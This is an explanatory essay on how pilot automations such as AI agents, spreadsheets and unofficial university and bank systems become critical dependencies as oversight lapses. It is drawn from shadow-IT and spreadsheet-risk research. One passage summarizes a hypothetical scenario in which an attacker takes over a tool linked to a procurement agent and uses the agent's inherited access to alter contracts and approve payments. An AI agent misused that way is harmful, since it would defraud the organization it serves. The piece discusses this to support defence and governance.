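# How experimental AI automations become critical infrastructure inside organizations

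## How a trial becomes a critical dependency

A critical dependency is a system whose failure or removal would stop or corrupt important work. Organizations choose many of these deliberately. A hospital that buys a patient-record system, for example, knows that its wards will depend on it and employs people to keep it running. Other systems become critical without anyone planning it. Someone builds a small automation as a test, it works, and a year later a department cannot pay its bills without it. Practitioners call such a system "load-bearing". This has happened with spreadsheets, small databases and scripts for decades, and it has begun to happen with AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses and carries out steps using tools, data and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other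 systems.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing company builds an agent in March to sort supplier invoices. The clerk is not a programmer and writes the instructions in plain English on an online service that offers free accounts. Every morning the agent opens the accounts mailbox with the clerk's own login, reads the new invoices, and copies the supplier, amount and due date of each into a shared table. The clerk names it "invoice test", plans to run it for a month, and checks every row against the original invoice.

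At this point the agent is a pilot, a use meant to be limited in scale and time, to learn whether something works. It is also an end-user application, which is any spreadsheet, script, database or agent that its users built for themselves without professional developers. And because the clerk sees no reason to bother the IT department about a test, it is shadow IT, technology used for an organization's work without the IT department's approval or knowledge. Lending the agent a personal login was the quick way to get it running. Programmers would call that technical debt, a shortcut that creates more work for somebody later.

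The month ends and the agent keeps running, since it works and nobody has a reason to stop it. In May a colleague in purchasing finds the table and starts using it to decide which suppliers to call about disputed bills. The agent is now in production, which means it does real work and other people or systems act on its output. In July a finance analyst links the weekly payment report to the table, and the company pays its suppliers from that report. The analyst does not tell the clerk, who by now checks only an occasional row. The agent has become a critical dependency, because if it stopped or began to enter wrong dates, the company would pay some suppliers late and others too early.

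In October the clerk takes a job in the sales department. The clerk had filled the role of owner, the named person answerable for a system's behavior, upkeep and retirement, but nobody had written that down, so nobody thinks to pass the role on. The agent still opens the mailbox every morning. It is now an orphaned automation, one that still runs or holds access after its owner has left or its purpose has ended.

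Between March and October, the people around the agent changed what they did with its output, each for a sensible reason, while its instructions stayed the same.

### Reliance, control and label

Three properties of the agent can change independently: how much other people and systems rely on it, how much control anyone applies to it (testing, access limits, monitoring, a second person who understands it), and what the organization officially calls it. A manager could declare the invoice agent a "production system" without testing anything. An approved and carefully monitored system can lose all its users. This section is about the case where reliance grows while the control and label stay as they were in the first month.

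Reliance on a system is hard to see from inside it, because it depends on the system's connections to others. *Shadow IT Systems* (Fürstenau and Rothe, 2014) proposes finding a company's critical unofficial systems by mapping its applications and the information that flows between them as a network, then applying centrality measures, which rate each system by its position. One measure counts a system's connections, and another counts how many of the routes between other systems run through it. The method treats the most central unofficial systems as the most critical. In March, the invoice agent connected a mailbox to a table, and removing it would have meant some extra typing for the clerk. By July, every route from a supplier's invoice to the payment report ran through it. Its centrality had risen because an analyst added a connection that the clerk had no way of knowing about.

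Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), used simpler signs. *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* (2009) recounts that the FSA expected a business-critical system to have more than one user, do a cyclical or repetitive task, and process data, for instance by combining or checking it. The FSA also expected that the user probably would not know the right answer. The invoice agent did a repetitive task and processed data from its first day, but the other two signs appeared later. In March its only user knew the right answer from reading the invoices. In July it had several users, including the finance analyst, who had never seen an invoice. The FSA did not object to spreadsheets in critical roles and considered user-built applications essential to efficient business. It observed that critical spreadsheets typically began as one-off spreadsheets that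 people kept because they did a useful routine job.

*Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019) reproduces a form that the Wesleyan Group, a British financial-services company, used to score reliance and control separately. Each department used it to assess spreadsheets and applications that had no official support. The department scored materiality as 1 (day-to-day internal use only), 2 (management reporting or key business decisions), or 3 (financial or regulatory reporting, or confidential information). It scored complexity separately, and scored control from 1 for bad to 3 for good. The invoice agent would have scored 1 for materiality in March and at least 2 in July, with no improvement in control. But a form that the clerk filled in during March would still show the March score in October unless someone updated it.

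An automation's label can change without any change in how many people depend on it. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shadow IT, which a department runs covertly, from business-managed IT, which it runs openly, either in agreement with the IT department or sharing responsibility with it. The invoice agent would have moved from the first category to the second if the clerk had emailed IT and IT had agreed, but just as many people would have depended on it and it would have been no better protected against a wrong date.

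The labels "pilot" and "production" can become inaccurate in the same way. US federal agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, whose *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines the stages. A pilot is a use that an agency has deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity. An operational use is one that the agency is actively authorizing or using to support its functions or mission, so use alone is enough to qualify. By that definition, the invoice agent became operational in May, when the colleague in purchasing started to work from its table, regardless of its name. Somebody would still have had to notice and change the entry.

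Reliance runs ahead mostly because new users can join whenever it is convenient, without anyone's permission, while control and label tend to be discussed at events such as a purchase, a launch or an audit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together, illustrates this with a scenario. An organization gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle procurement, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the procurement agent, inherits all of the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Like the invoice example, the scenario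 is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a review can be adequate when it is done and still cover almost none of the later risk.

### What it means for oversight to lapse

Oversight of an automation has effectively lapsed if nobody knows it exists, nobody is answerable for it, nobody would notice a fault in it, or nobody could switch it off safely. For example, everyone in the finance department may know about the invoice agent but not know whom to ask about it.

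An IT department may not know that an agent exists. It learns what software it has largely from purchases, installers and lists of approved products, and a home-made agent may appear in none of them. According to Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, the employee who writes such an agent is not hiding anything, but the agent has no product name, installer or digital signature. On the network it looks like any other encrypted connection. They built a detector that scans Windows laptops every hour for a combination of signs, such as a program that contacts a known language-model service and also runs commands on the machine. In a small test on one workstation, it found every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. It does not look for agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, as the invoice agent does.

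An organization has to discover an unofficial system before it can deliberately remedy it. Until then, the system can only keep running or break. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2021) studied 27 unofficial systems and found four outcomes once an organization had identified one: it phased the system out, replaced it, passed it to the IT department, or left it with the business unit as an acknowledged system.

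When an automation falls between departments, there tends to be nobody answerable for it. Murphy (2008), in *Spreadsheet Hell*, noted that companies treated spreadsheets as critical but often had no identifiable person managing them, because the job fell between the IT department and the business users. With agents, the problem gets worse when staff change jobs or leave. Most large employers have a joiner–mover–leaver process for granting, changing and withdrawing access as staff arrive, change jobs and leave. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), organizations create accounts for software outside this process, and an account from a finished project can keep its access to a customer database indefinitely. The invoice agent has a slightly different problem because it uses a human's login. If the process works in October, the company withdraws the clerk's access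 to the accounts mailbox, the agent stops, and nobody in finance can work out why. If the process fails, the agent keeps reading a mailbox that its builder no longer has a reason to read.

When the builder moves to a new job, the knowledge of why the agent was built leaves too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running, and adds that "the agent stores the instruction, not the purpose". The clerk wanted to save typing and knew that the due dates were rough, but the analyst who built the payment report had no warning of this.

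Faults go unnoticed when the output keeps arriving. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices, and the agent starts to copy the invoice date into the column for due dates. Every row is still full and every date is plausible. This is a silent failure, meaning a fault after which a system still appears to work, or stops without anyone being told. The clerk who checked each row in March would have caught it within a day. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a real case of this risk in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an agent built by staff had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would detect a fault in the agent and who would get the alert, no one could answer. This is a single anecdote, and the paper does not report that the agent failed, but the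 people involved were capable lawyers and specialists who had never needed to learn how engineers keep a service reliable.

Stopping the invoice agent takes one click, but the payment report may then come out empty or, worse, repeat last week's figures. Whoever stops the agent needs to know beforehand that the report depends on it. The agent's access also needs to be removed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that merely revoking an agent's identity can leave its registration and its trusted connections to other systems in place, as a dormant way in. Proper removal means deleting the identity, taking it off every access list, and moving or closing whatever data the agent held.

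### How an agent differs from a spreadsheet

Much of this would also be true of an invoice spreadsheet. Someone who understands the work builds it in an afternoon, without engineers, and it is useful immediately. It spreads through copies and links to people the builder has never met, few of whom know how it calculates its figures. Levy and Berger write that an agent looks to its user like a static office document, such as a spreadsheet, but operates like a live online service that depends on a changing set of other services.

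An agent acts on its own, while a spreadsheet usually does nothing until someone opens it, and that person has at least a chance to notice an odd total. The invoice agent runs at six in the morning, and a slightly more ambitious version could email suppliers or schedule the payments. A mistake would then reach people outside the organization before anyone inside had read it.

An agent needs credentials to act, which makes a forgotten agent more dangerous than a forgotten file. An old spreadsheet exposes only the data inside it, but anyone who takes control of an old agent with a working login, or manipulates it into misusing its access, can reach everything the login opens. The actions then appear in the logs under a trusted name, which delays detection, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

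The agent also depends on a model that its supplier can replace with a newer version. The same instructions may then produce different behavior, whereas a formula that added up a column correctly last year will do so again this year. Levy and Berger list other causes of decline that involve no action by the user: a connected service changes the format of its data, a permission expires, or the index the agent uses to search documents goes out of date. Notice of such changes can be poor. One participant interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI use in critical infrastructure, complained that vendors "just change stuff" without meeting the customer's own security or governance standards. Many agents may also share one model, so a bad update can affect all of them at once.

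None of these differences is absolute. Some of the worst spreadsheets also contain small programs, pull in live data and store passwords, but agents routinely do all three.

AI agents have also come into wide use only very recently. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted the publicly available tools that agents can call on, such as connectors for reading files or sending messages, and found about 4,900 in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. The count doesn't cover agents at work inside companies, but it suggests how little time anyone has had to observe what happens to an agent after its builder leaves or its original purpose ends. Researchers have studied these later stages in spreadsheets and other unofficial systems for decades, and have interviewed the people who found them and had to decide what to do. Their work is a good guide to how colleagues come to depend on a tool and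 how it ends up without an owner, because both depend on people's habits at work. It is a much weaker guide to what happens when the model an agent runs on changes.

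## An unofficial system at a university, and what research on shadow IT adds

*The Design of an Integrated Online Learning Environment*, a 1996 paper by David Jones and Renay Buchanan, described a website where their whole department at Central Queensland University, in Australia, could teach its courses. The department's students were growing in number and variety, and its usual teaching methods were under strain. The site went live in 1997 as Webfuse, which Jones intended as both a research project and a working service. By 2009 more than 12,000 students and 1,100 staff were using it. By then senior managers had ordered parts of it shut down and later changed their minds. The central IT division, where people had called it "feral", had taken it over.

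The fullest accounts come from two people who worked there. For *Shadow Systems*, Sandy Behrens (2009) interviewed 17 people, including Webfuse's developers, users and sponsors, staff of the IT division, and senior managers, and checked what they told her against emails and policies. Jones (2012), who designed the system, used its history in *The life and death of Webfuse* to argue against the way universities usually choose teaching software. The two had also written papers together, so their accounts are not independent.

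### How use spread

Webfuse did badly at first. By early 1999 only five of 60 academics made any significant use of it, and Jones himself made half of all the edits. Between 1999 and 2002 the faculty that ran it opened new campuses and doubled its student numbers, mainly by recruiting fee-paying students from overseas, until it taught 30% of the university's students. To handle the extra administration, the developers added tools such as online assignment submission, a timetable generator and a database of academic misconduct cases.

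Webfuse made up for shortcomings in two kinds of official system. One was the learning management system, which holds course materials, discussions and assignments. The university officially adopted WebCT for this in 1999 and Blackboard in 2004. The other was PeopleSoft, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system that the university began using in 2001. An ERP system is a suite of linked programs meant to handle most of an organization's records and finances. Getting a class list out of PeopleSoft took 26 steps and two separate applications, which Behrens and Sedera confirmed by watching a demonstration (*Why Do Shadow Systems Exist after an ERP Implementation?*, 2004).

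Entering final grades was worse. Staff had to read PeopleSoft's report line by line to find any result that had failed to load, and some courses had 2,000 results. An administrator mentioned this to a Webfuse developer, who added a function to upload the grades. An academic told Behrens that the job now took two clicks and a look at the errors. The function became one of Webfuse's most popular, and grades were now reaching the university's official records through an unofficial system.

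Smaller tools spread in the same way. Jones made a form, the "course barometer", that let his own students comment anonymously during term. From 2001 to 2005 it was a compulsory part of every Webfuse course site, and in 2007 and 2008 the university used it in a campaign to gather feedback across all its faculties. In 2006 he wrote a program to collect his students' blogs for marking, and it eventually served more than 2,050 students.

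Jones reports that at the end of 2003 all 302 of the faculty's courses had a Webfuse site, while only 15% of courses in the other faculties had one on WebCT. That comparison overstates Webfuse's lead, because Webfuse created a site for every course automatically, while lecturers had to request one on WebCT. He therefore also counted only the features that people used, and Webfuse was still well ahead of Blackboard in discussion, assessment and course evaluation. The other faculties were negotiating for access to Webfuse by 2003, which is better evidence of its value.

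### How management reacted, and how it ended

Managers worried most about what they called the "hit by a bus" scenario, in which the one person who understands an unofficial system suddenly disappears. The faculty had largely dealt with this. The Webfuse team kept its documentation up to date and made sure that at least two people knew how to do each critical task, and the university's personnel department had approved a job description for each member. Managers were still bothered that Webfuse lay outside the IT division's control. Yet a manager in that division admitted to Behrens that Webfuse would probably have been less successful there, because the division's procedures were slow and its priorities already fixed.

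In August 2003 someone told senior managers that Webfuse was showing inaccurate information. The managers ordered parts of it shut down immediately, and the team obeyed, although many staff relied on those parts daily to run their courses. Senior academics protested. The person who had passed on the report turned out to have misunderstood, and the managers withdrew the order. They seem to have learned only from the complaints how many people depended on Webfuse.

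Support for Webfuse also depended on who was in charge. When one senior figure left, a successor who disliked the system took over, and Behrens's interviewees believed this led to its transfer to the IT division in 2005 or 2006. The division moved members of the support team to other projects. When Behrens published in February 2009, many people thought Webfuse would not survive.

A month later the university announced that a new system, Moodle, would replace Webfuse by the first term of 2010. The announcement, *Not Sure What Moodle Is?* (CQUniversity, 2009), listed Webfuse beside Blackboard as one of the university's "two existing" learning management systems, which gave Webfuse an official-sounding label shortly before its planned replacement. In the second term of 2009 the university ran what it called a pilot of Moodle, with 35 courses and 2,731 enrolments (CQUniversity, 2009). It had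 already decided on the switch, so the pilot was meant to prepare for it and gather feedback. In mid-2012 some of Webfuse's functions were still in use, although the university no longer officially supported the system.

### Why such systems arise and persist

Behrens and Sedera looked for a general explanation five years before Behrens published the Webfuse study. They interviewed 11 people at the same university, read 27 documents, and compared three systems that duplicated or extended PeopleSoft: a faculty's web portal for enrolment data, an academic's own tracker for consulting money, and a reporting tool that the IT division itself ran. They concluded that such a system appears when the official one falls far enough short of what people need. Money, skills and backing then determine what kind of system people build. A dean paid web developers to build the portal, while the academic made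 the tracker alone.

The gap lasted because the people who could close it had other work. PeopleSoft's support staff said a request might take six months or never be answered. At the end of 2001 the state government's auditors had given the university a qualified report, meaning they had reservations about its accounts. Fixing that took priority throughout 2002, and academics' requests had to wait. The reporting tool also shows how much it matters whether a system belongs to an official department. It duplicated PeopleSoft too, but one of the IT division's staff told Behrens and Sedera that nobody asked the division why it needed the tool.

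If this explanation is right, AI agents should make unofficial systems more common even where official software has not become worse. An employee may now be able to spend an afternoon filling a gap in that software that once required money from a dean's budget.

At a much larger organization, researchers again found staff building around an ERP system, but gave a more political explanation. Kerr, Houghton and Burgess (2007), in *Power Relationships that Lead to the Development of Feral Systems*, studied an Australian transport utility with over 13,000 employees that was installing the ERP system SAP R/3. They interviewed 31 people along one supply chain before the installation and 16 a year after it, and one of the researchers worked at the company three days a week for three months. They call a system "feral" if employees build it to get around the official system without management's approval.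 One analyst, for example, kept a spreadsheet of the faxes that arrived whenever a supplier dispatched goods, and said, "I would struggle to function without it." SAP added the goods to its inventory only when the receiving station acknowledged them, which was too late to warn customers about a problem.

Kerr and colleagues attribute such systems to a struggle between managers. Finance managers had insisted on SAP, while operational managers preferred the software it replaced and built their own tools to regain some control. The interviews are better evidence of what people needed than of this motive. A construction engineer described a home-made materials database before SAP R/3 went live, so R/3 cannot have been the reason for it. The researchers accept that some feral systems may have been left over from earlier years, and suspect that some staff did not know what SAP could do. One of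 the three researchers was also a general manager at the utility. But Houghton and Kerr's *A study into the creation of feral information systems* (2006) had already reported a similar pattern from interviews at a large government-owned corporation, where some staff ignored a rigid SAP system.

Colleagues' behavior also matters. In their research overview *Shadow IT*, Haag and Eckhardt (2017) point out that an employee may start using an unapproved messaging app because the rest of the team uses it, even if nothing is wrong with the official software. Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019) compared users and nonusers of shadow IT in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*. Users were more willing to accept excuses for breaking the rules if they thought others were breaking them too, while nonusers accepted the excuses if they expected the unapproved tool to bring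 benefits.

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 works on shadow IT published between 2000 and 2018 and found that they drew on more than 30 theories, none of them dominant. They sorted the causes of shadow IT into things that make it possible, things that motivate it, and missing barriers.

### Uncontrolled risk or useful innovation?

Many organizations see shadow IT mainly as a danger. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, warns that a university department's home-made finance system can amount to a second set of accounts, which creates extra work and unreliable data. Haag and Eckhardt also list the risks of weaker security, breaches of law or contract, and poor decisions based on data from scattered or unknown sources. Evidence from the transport utility gives this view some support. A senior manager there complained that some departments planned in private spreadsheets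 that never fed into the corporate plan, and the researchers mention recent trouble with "missing" stock.

Webfuse supports it less well. The IT division did lack control, but the team had reduced its dependence on any one person, and the alarm about inaccurate data was false. One false alarm does not show that Webfuse's data were generally accurate. The worst disruption Behrens describes came from the order to shut the system down. Jones does not say how much the faculty spent on developers while the university was also paying for official systems, so readers cannot judge whether the duplication was worth its cost.

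Other researchers consider local systems useful and want organizations to manage them openly. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017) describe how business and IT departments can divide the tasks of running such a system, depending on its risks, its scope, and how specialized and uncertain the work is. Kopper and colleagues (2018), in *Shadow IT and Business-managed IT*, proposed the term "business-managed IT" for the result, because a system that operates openly no longer fits the definition of shadow IT.

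Webfuse fits neither term neatly. A faculty paid for it and the personnel department knew its staff, so it was never secret, but the IT division had not agreed to it. While the faculty ran it, Webfuse had much of what advocates of business-managed IT hope for: developers who understood the work, quick changes and proper documentation. But it depended on having an ally in senior management. The IT division then took over the system and its team, and support declined, as users had predicted. This is a reason to be careful about moving a local system away from the people who know it. The case doesn't test shared management, because the faculty and the IT division did not divide the work between them.

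Removing such systems may also work only briefly. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017), in *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations*, describe a cycle in which departments that are distant from IT and short of time build their own systems. The organization, worried about risk, then retires or centralizes them, and if the original pressures remain, departments build new ones. Haag and Eckhardt hypothesize that outright bans make matters worse by driving people to hide what they use, but they left this for others to test.

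### The systems that nobody studied

Behrens picked a popular system at her own employer because researchers struggle to get access to unofficial systems. That was sensible, but it meant her study began with a success. Suppose 200 employees each build a small tool, 190 of the tools fall out of use within a year, and ten become critical. A researcher who arrives three years later and asks about important unofficial systems will hear about the ten, and would hear much the same whether the employees had built 20 tools or 20,000. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Webfuse had five serious users in early 1999 and could easily have fallen out of use too.

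The bias affects explanations as well as numbers. Webfuse had a responsive developer and filled a real gap, but the same may be true of many tools that fell out of use. Without studying those tools, nobody can tell which conditions made the difference. Most of the research has this problem to some degree. Of the 107 works in the review by Klotz and colleagues, 63 were qualitative, and most of those relied on case studies or interviews. Behrens and Sedera wrote in 2004 that nobody knew how often shadow systems persist after an organization installs an ERP system.

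Surveys reach more people, but they measure how many use shadow IT rather than how much an organization depends on it. Haag and Eckhardt repeat a trade article's figure that 80% of end users deploy shadow IT. Someone who once put a work file on Dropbox counts towards that figure just as much as the analyst with the spreadsheet of faxes. Surveys of unapproved AI use have the same limitation.

Some critical systems are missing from the research too, because their users keep them secret. Haag and Eckhardt think these may be the most dangerous, and they are also the hardest to study ethically. So the share of unofficial systems that become critical could be lower than the case studies suggest, or the studies could be missing some of the worst cases. To find out, somebody would have to list tools when people first build them and check each one a year or two later. A company whose staff build agents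 on a platform it controls may already have a dated list of them, though it would not include agents built elsewhere.

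## Spreadsheets that became critical systems in banks

Researchers have studied spreadsheets for much longer than AI agents, and banks are a good place to study them because they use so many. In *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London*, Croll (2007) reported on telephone interviews from 2005 with 23 senior people in London's financial district, including bankers, auditors, actuaries and regulators. Croll promised them anonymity and took notes by hand instead of recording the calls, which lasted about half an hour each. They had received the title and abstract of the planned paper a few days earlier, so they could tell where the questions were leading. The interviews were a good way to get frank descriptions from people who would never have put them in writing, but they could not reliably show how common anything was.

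### Interviews in the City of London

Croll first meant to rank spreadsheets by the sums of money in them. A regulator then described a scale its own organization planned to use, which ranks spreadsheets by the harm a serious error could do. Croll adapted this scale into six levels.

| Level | What a serious error could do |
|---|---|
| Critical | Compromise a government, regulator, financial market or other major public body, and break the law or a duty to clients or shareholders |
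| Key | Significantly misstate a business's assets, costs, profits or taxes, with a risk of bad publicity or civil claims |
| Important | Damage the user's job performance or career, with little direct effect on the organization |
| Store and retrieve | Little harm; the spreadsheet serves as a simple database |
| Expired | Little harm; the spreadsheet is over three years old and survives only as a record |
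| Personal | Little harm; the spreadsheet helps one person with everyday work |

"Critical" has a narrower meaning here than in "critical dependency". A spreadsheet that a company needed to close its accounts would probably rank only as Key. The scale also covers only errors, so it would leave out a spreadsheet that is always right but whose loss would stop a department's work. The regulator was aware of that danger, since it wanted at least two people at the firm and two at the regulator to know what each Critical spreadsheet was for.

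The interviewees described an industry that could not operate without spreadsheets. "Critical – couldn't run the bank without them", said one. Traders worked out prices in a spreadsheet, then entered the deals into the bank's main systems. For some complex deals the spreadsheet remained the main record, which a court might ask to see years later. Croll also asked for comments on an internet forum, where one contributor said that if a customer wanted a trade the official booking system could not handle, the bank booked it in a spreadsheet. It added a few hundredths of a percentage point to cover the extra risk and upkeep, though the contributor admitted that the amount was subjective.

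Almost everyone who built or changed these spreadsheets was self-taught. Specialist programmers sometimes supplied well-built components, which traders, sales staff and analysts later altered as they pleased. In fund management, where people changed jobs often, one worry was that the knowledge built into complex spreadsheets would be lost when they left.

Some spreadsheets were much better controlled. Under Britain's Private Finance Initiative, companies built and ran schools, hospitals and prisons in return for an annual charge, which a spreadsheet calculated. The contract named this spreadsheet as "the financial model" and specified who was responsible for it and how often to run it over the 20 to 30 years of the project. Reviewers inspected these models cell by cell. In rail privatization, a bid qualified only if its spreadsheet met the required modelling standards. These models were as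 easy to break as any trader's spreadsheet, but everyone involved knew from the start that large sums depended on them.

Croll found that some other firms vehemently denied the risk and that, in the worst cases, senior managers concealed the spreadsheets. A managing director at a regulator, whom Croll quotes but did not interview, offered a less sinister explanation. In the director's account, senior managers regarded systems on personal computers as "a temporary solution" that some larger system would eventually absorb, so they forgot to apply the controls they would have demanded of the larger system. Calling a system temporary gave managers a reason to put off controls for as long as its replacement was supposedly coming, much as calling an AI agent a pilot does.

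Two of the 23 interviewees volunteered that spreadsheet errors had recently contributed to losses of "many tens of millions of pounds". Nobody outside their firms could check this, and the paper gives no details of either error. Croll also estimated that up to 30% of the City's roughly 317,000 finance jobs involved spreadsheets in the top three levels, but did not explain the estimate. Croll belonged to the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, whose members already considered spreadsheets dangerous. The numbers are guesses, but the interviewees' accounts of how people worked are convincing, since bankers had little to gain by inventing them.

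### How a one-off spreadsheet becomes routine

Bank supervisors also saw these systems, from outside the banks. An employee of the FSA, the former British regulator, gave the main talk at the Interest Group's conference in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2007. *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, also by Croll, summarizes all four talks.

The 2004 talk, which drew on years of supervising banks' systems, described what typically happens to a spreadsheet after its builder decides to keep it. The task is useful but dull, so the builder hands it to someone who is paid less, with instructions. The new operator does not understand what the spreadsheet is doing, can only follow the instructions literally, and has little reason beyond pay to care whether the answer is right.

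The handover helps explain why one of the FSA's four signs of a business-critical system was a user who probably does not know the right answer. The builder usually had a fair idea of the answer and would have questioned an absurd total, whereas the operator sends it on. The only person who might have noticed a fault no longer sees the results, although the spreadsheet is unchanged and the delegation looks sensible to a manager.

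The FSA also explained why the builder rarely prepares for this moment. People who build their own tools know exactly what they need, but they would rather spend their time on something else. Documentation and tests mostly benefit whoever takes over the tool, so it makes sense for a busy trader to skip them, even though this causes problems for the bank later.

In 2003 the FSA described a "budget paradox". When a department asked for an IT project, the firm generally could not find the money. Yet some salaried employee could always find the time, and some money from outside the IT budget, to build a substitute, which implied that the firm could afford the system. The substitute's cost was less visible, because a £200,000 project needs approval, while a hundred afternoons of an analyst's time appear only in the salary bill. The FSA added that such systems were cheap to develop but caused expensive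 disasters.

Attitudes improved over the four years. In 2003 senior managers thought user-built systems were bad and wanted to replace them with large official ones, while IT auditors tended to treat spreadsheets as the users' problem. By the later talks many firms had given up on replacing spreadsheets and accepted them as permanent. Auditors mentioned them more often, partly because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, required companies to show they had adequate controls over financial reporting. Firms still had little budget for training, which would have helped.

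Attitudes had improved, but working controls did not always follow. According to *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, only about 25 departments in the City had installed software for managing spreadsheets by 2009. One very large institution with more than 750 business-critical spreadsheets had hired over 30 contractors to check and repair them before placing them under formal control. Other organizations placed spreadsheets under control without testing them first, which could lock in existing errors. One or two very large firms had set up manual controls, which Croll expected to fall into disrepair within a year or so.

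### Three ways to acquire an application

Spreadsheets reach their users in several ways, which call for different precautions. Grossman (2008), in *Source Code Protection for Applications Written in Microsoft Excel and Google Spreadsheet*, proposed three categories. An intentional spreadsheet application is one that a developer builds for other people and deliberately gives them. A de facto application is a personal spreadsheet that became an application only because it spread to other people. An accidental legacy application is a spreadsheet that someone inherits when starting a new job. Grossman cites an earlier study in which one inherited spreadsheet led to a loss of several million dollars.

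A system can move from one category to another. The invoice agent from the opening example became a de facto application in May, when purchasing began to use its table. If the clerk's successor had taken it over in October, it would also have become an accidental legacy application. Only intentional applications have a point when somebody naturally asks who the users will be and what they might do wrong.

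Spreadsheets make unplanned spread worse because anyone who receives an ordinary one can usually change its formulas while using it, by accident or on purpose. Ten users may soon have ten different versions, and the builder can no longer correct them all. Grossman thought online spreadsheets might solve this by keeping one master copy that users could not edit.

*A Use Case-Engineering Resources Taxonomy for Analytical Spreadsheet Models* (Grossman and Mehrotra, 2023) sorts spreadsheets into nine categories. It combines three uses (a single analysis, a regular business process, or wide distribution) with three levels of the time, money and skill that went into building the spreadsheet (low, medium or high). A spreadsheet undergoes a "transition" if somebody plans its new use and invests in making it fit, and "evolution" if its use widens but the investment stays the same.

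A quickly made spreadsheet that has drifted into a regular process is a "field expedient" on this grid. Grossman and Mehrotra defend it because a rough tool today may be worth more than a good one next year. They could not think of a good reason to distribute such a spreadsheet widely, although they were optimistic that someone might find one. They call the grid preliminary and had not tested it on a sample of real spreadsheets, so it cannot show how often each type fails. Managers tend to avoid deciding whether a rough spreadsheet that was acceptable for one person's analysis is still acceptable when a weekly process depends on it, and the grid helps with that decision.

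### How often spreadsheets are wrong

*Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* reports that more than 90% of spreadsheets contain errors and that about half of the spreadsheet models large businesses use in their operations have material defects. It takes these figures from other research, including audits by Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson and reviews by Raymond Panko. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes spreadsheets with one wrong formula among a thousand correct ones.

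Even when few formulas are wrong, a large spreadsheet is very likely to contain an error. If 1% of formulas are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 300 formulas has a 95% chance. Real mistakes are not independent, since people copy a wrong formula down a whole column, but the calculation shows why checks find at least one error in almost every large spreadsheet.

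Powell, Baker and Lawson examined 50 spreadsheets that organizations were using and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of the cells that contained formulas, depending on how they defined an error. The lower figure counts only formulas that give a wrong result, while the higher one includes risky practices such as typing a tax rate directly into a formula, where it is easy to overlook when the rate changes. In a later study of 25 spreadsheets from five organizations, they estimated that many errors changed no result, others affected only unimportant parts, and some substantially changed important figures.

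Panko argued that critics were wrong to blame spreadsheets, because people are accurate about 96% to 98% of the time when they think and will therefore make mistakes in any software. If so, a professional system that replaces a bank's spreadsheet will still contain errors. But professional developers expect to make mistakes and test for them, while people who build spreadsheets seldom do. Because they don't look for errors, they become overconfident.

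Language models can now write spreadsheet formulas. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2024) compares the arrival of generative AI to that of the spreadsheet, because both are cheap and flexible and let non-programmers program. It warns that a model can present a wrong formula in an authoritative tone, and that only a user who knows the subject can tell. The builder of a traditional spreadsheet usually understood its formulas at the start, but a person who asks a model for a formula may not understand it even on the first day, like the FSA's low-paid operator.

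These error rates don't measure how much people depend on the spreadsheets. A wrong formula that would produce one wrong answer in a one-off analysis will produce one every week in a weekly report until someone notices.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 the Chief Investment Office of the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The press called the trader behind the positions the "London Whale". Managers limited the office's risk partly by using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on, say, 95 trading days out of 100. At the end of January 2012 the office began to calculate VaR with a new model that ran on Excel.

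The bank's internal task force described the model in an appendix to its report of January 2013. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the main passages. The office had given the job of building it to a mathematician in London who had worked for a company that built analytical models. The model was a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data by hand from each one to the next. That person could easily have pasted yesterday's prices, or put the right prices in the wrong column, and still got a plausible result.

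The office wanted the new model approved quickly because it had exceeded its VaR limit that January and the model gave a lower figure. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error Using Excel* quotes part of a January 23 email about keeping up the pressure for approval, sent by the trader the modeler reported to. The bank's Model Review Group noticed the copying and pasting and considered it prone to error, but approved the model with a plan that required the office to automate the calculation.

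The office never automated the model, but the approval stayed in force. The condition had made the approval easier to give. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for believing that the office could automate the model in the time allowed, and neither they nor the office's own risk managers checked afterwards whether it had. People continued to enter data by hand and often changed formulas and code. The modeler, who reported to the traders, also operated the model that measured the traders' risk.

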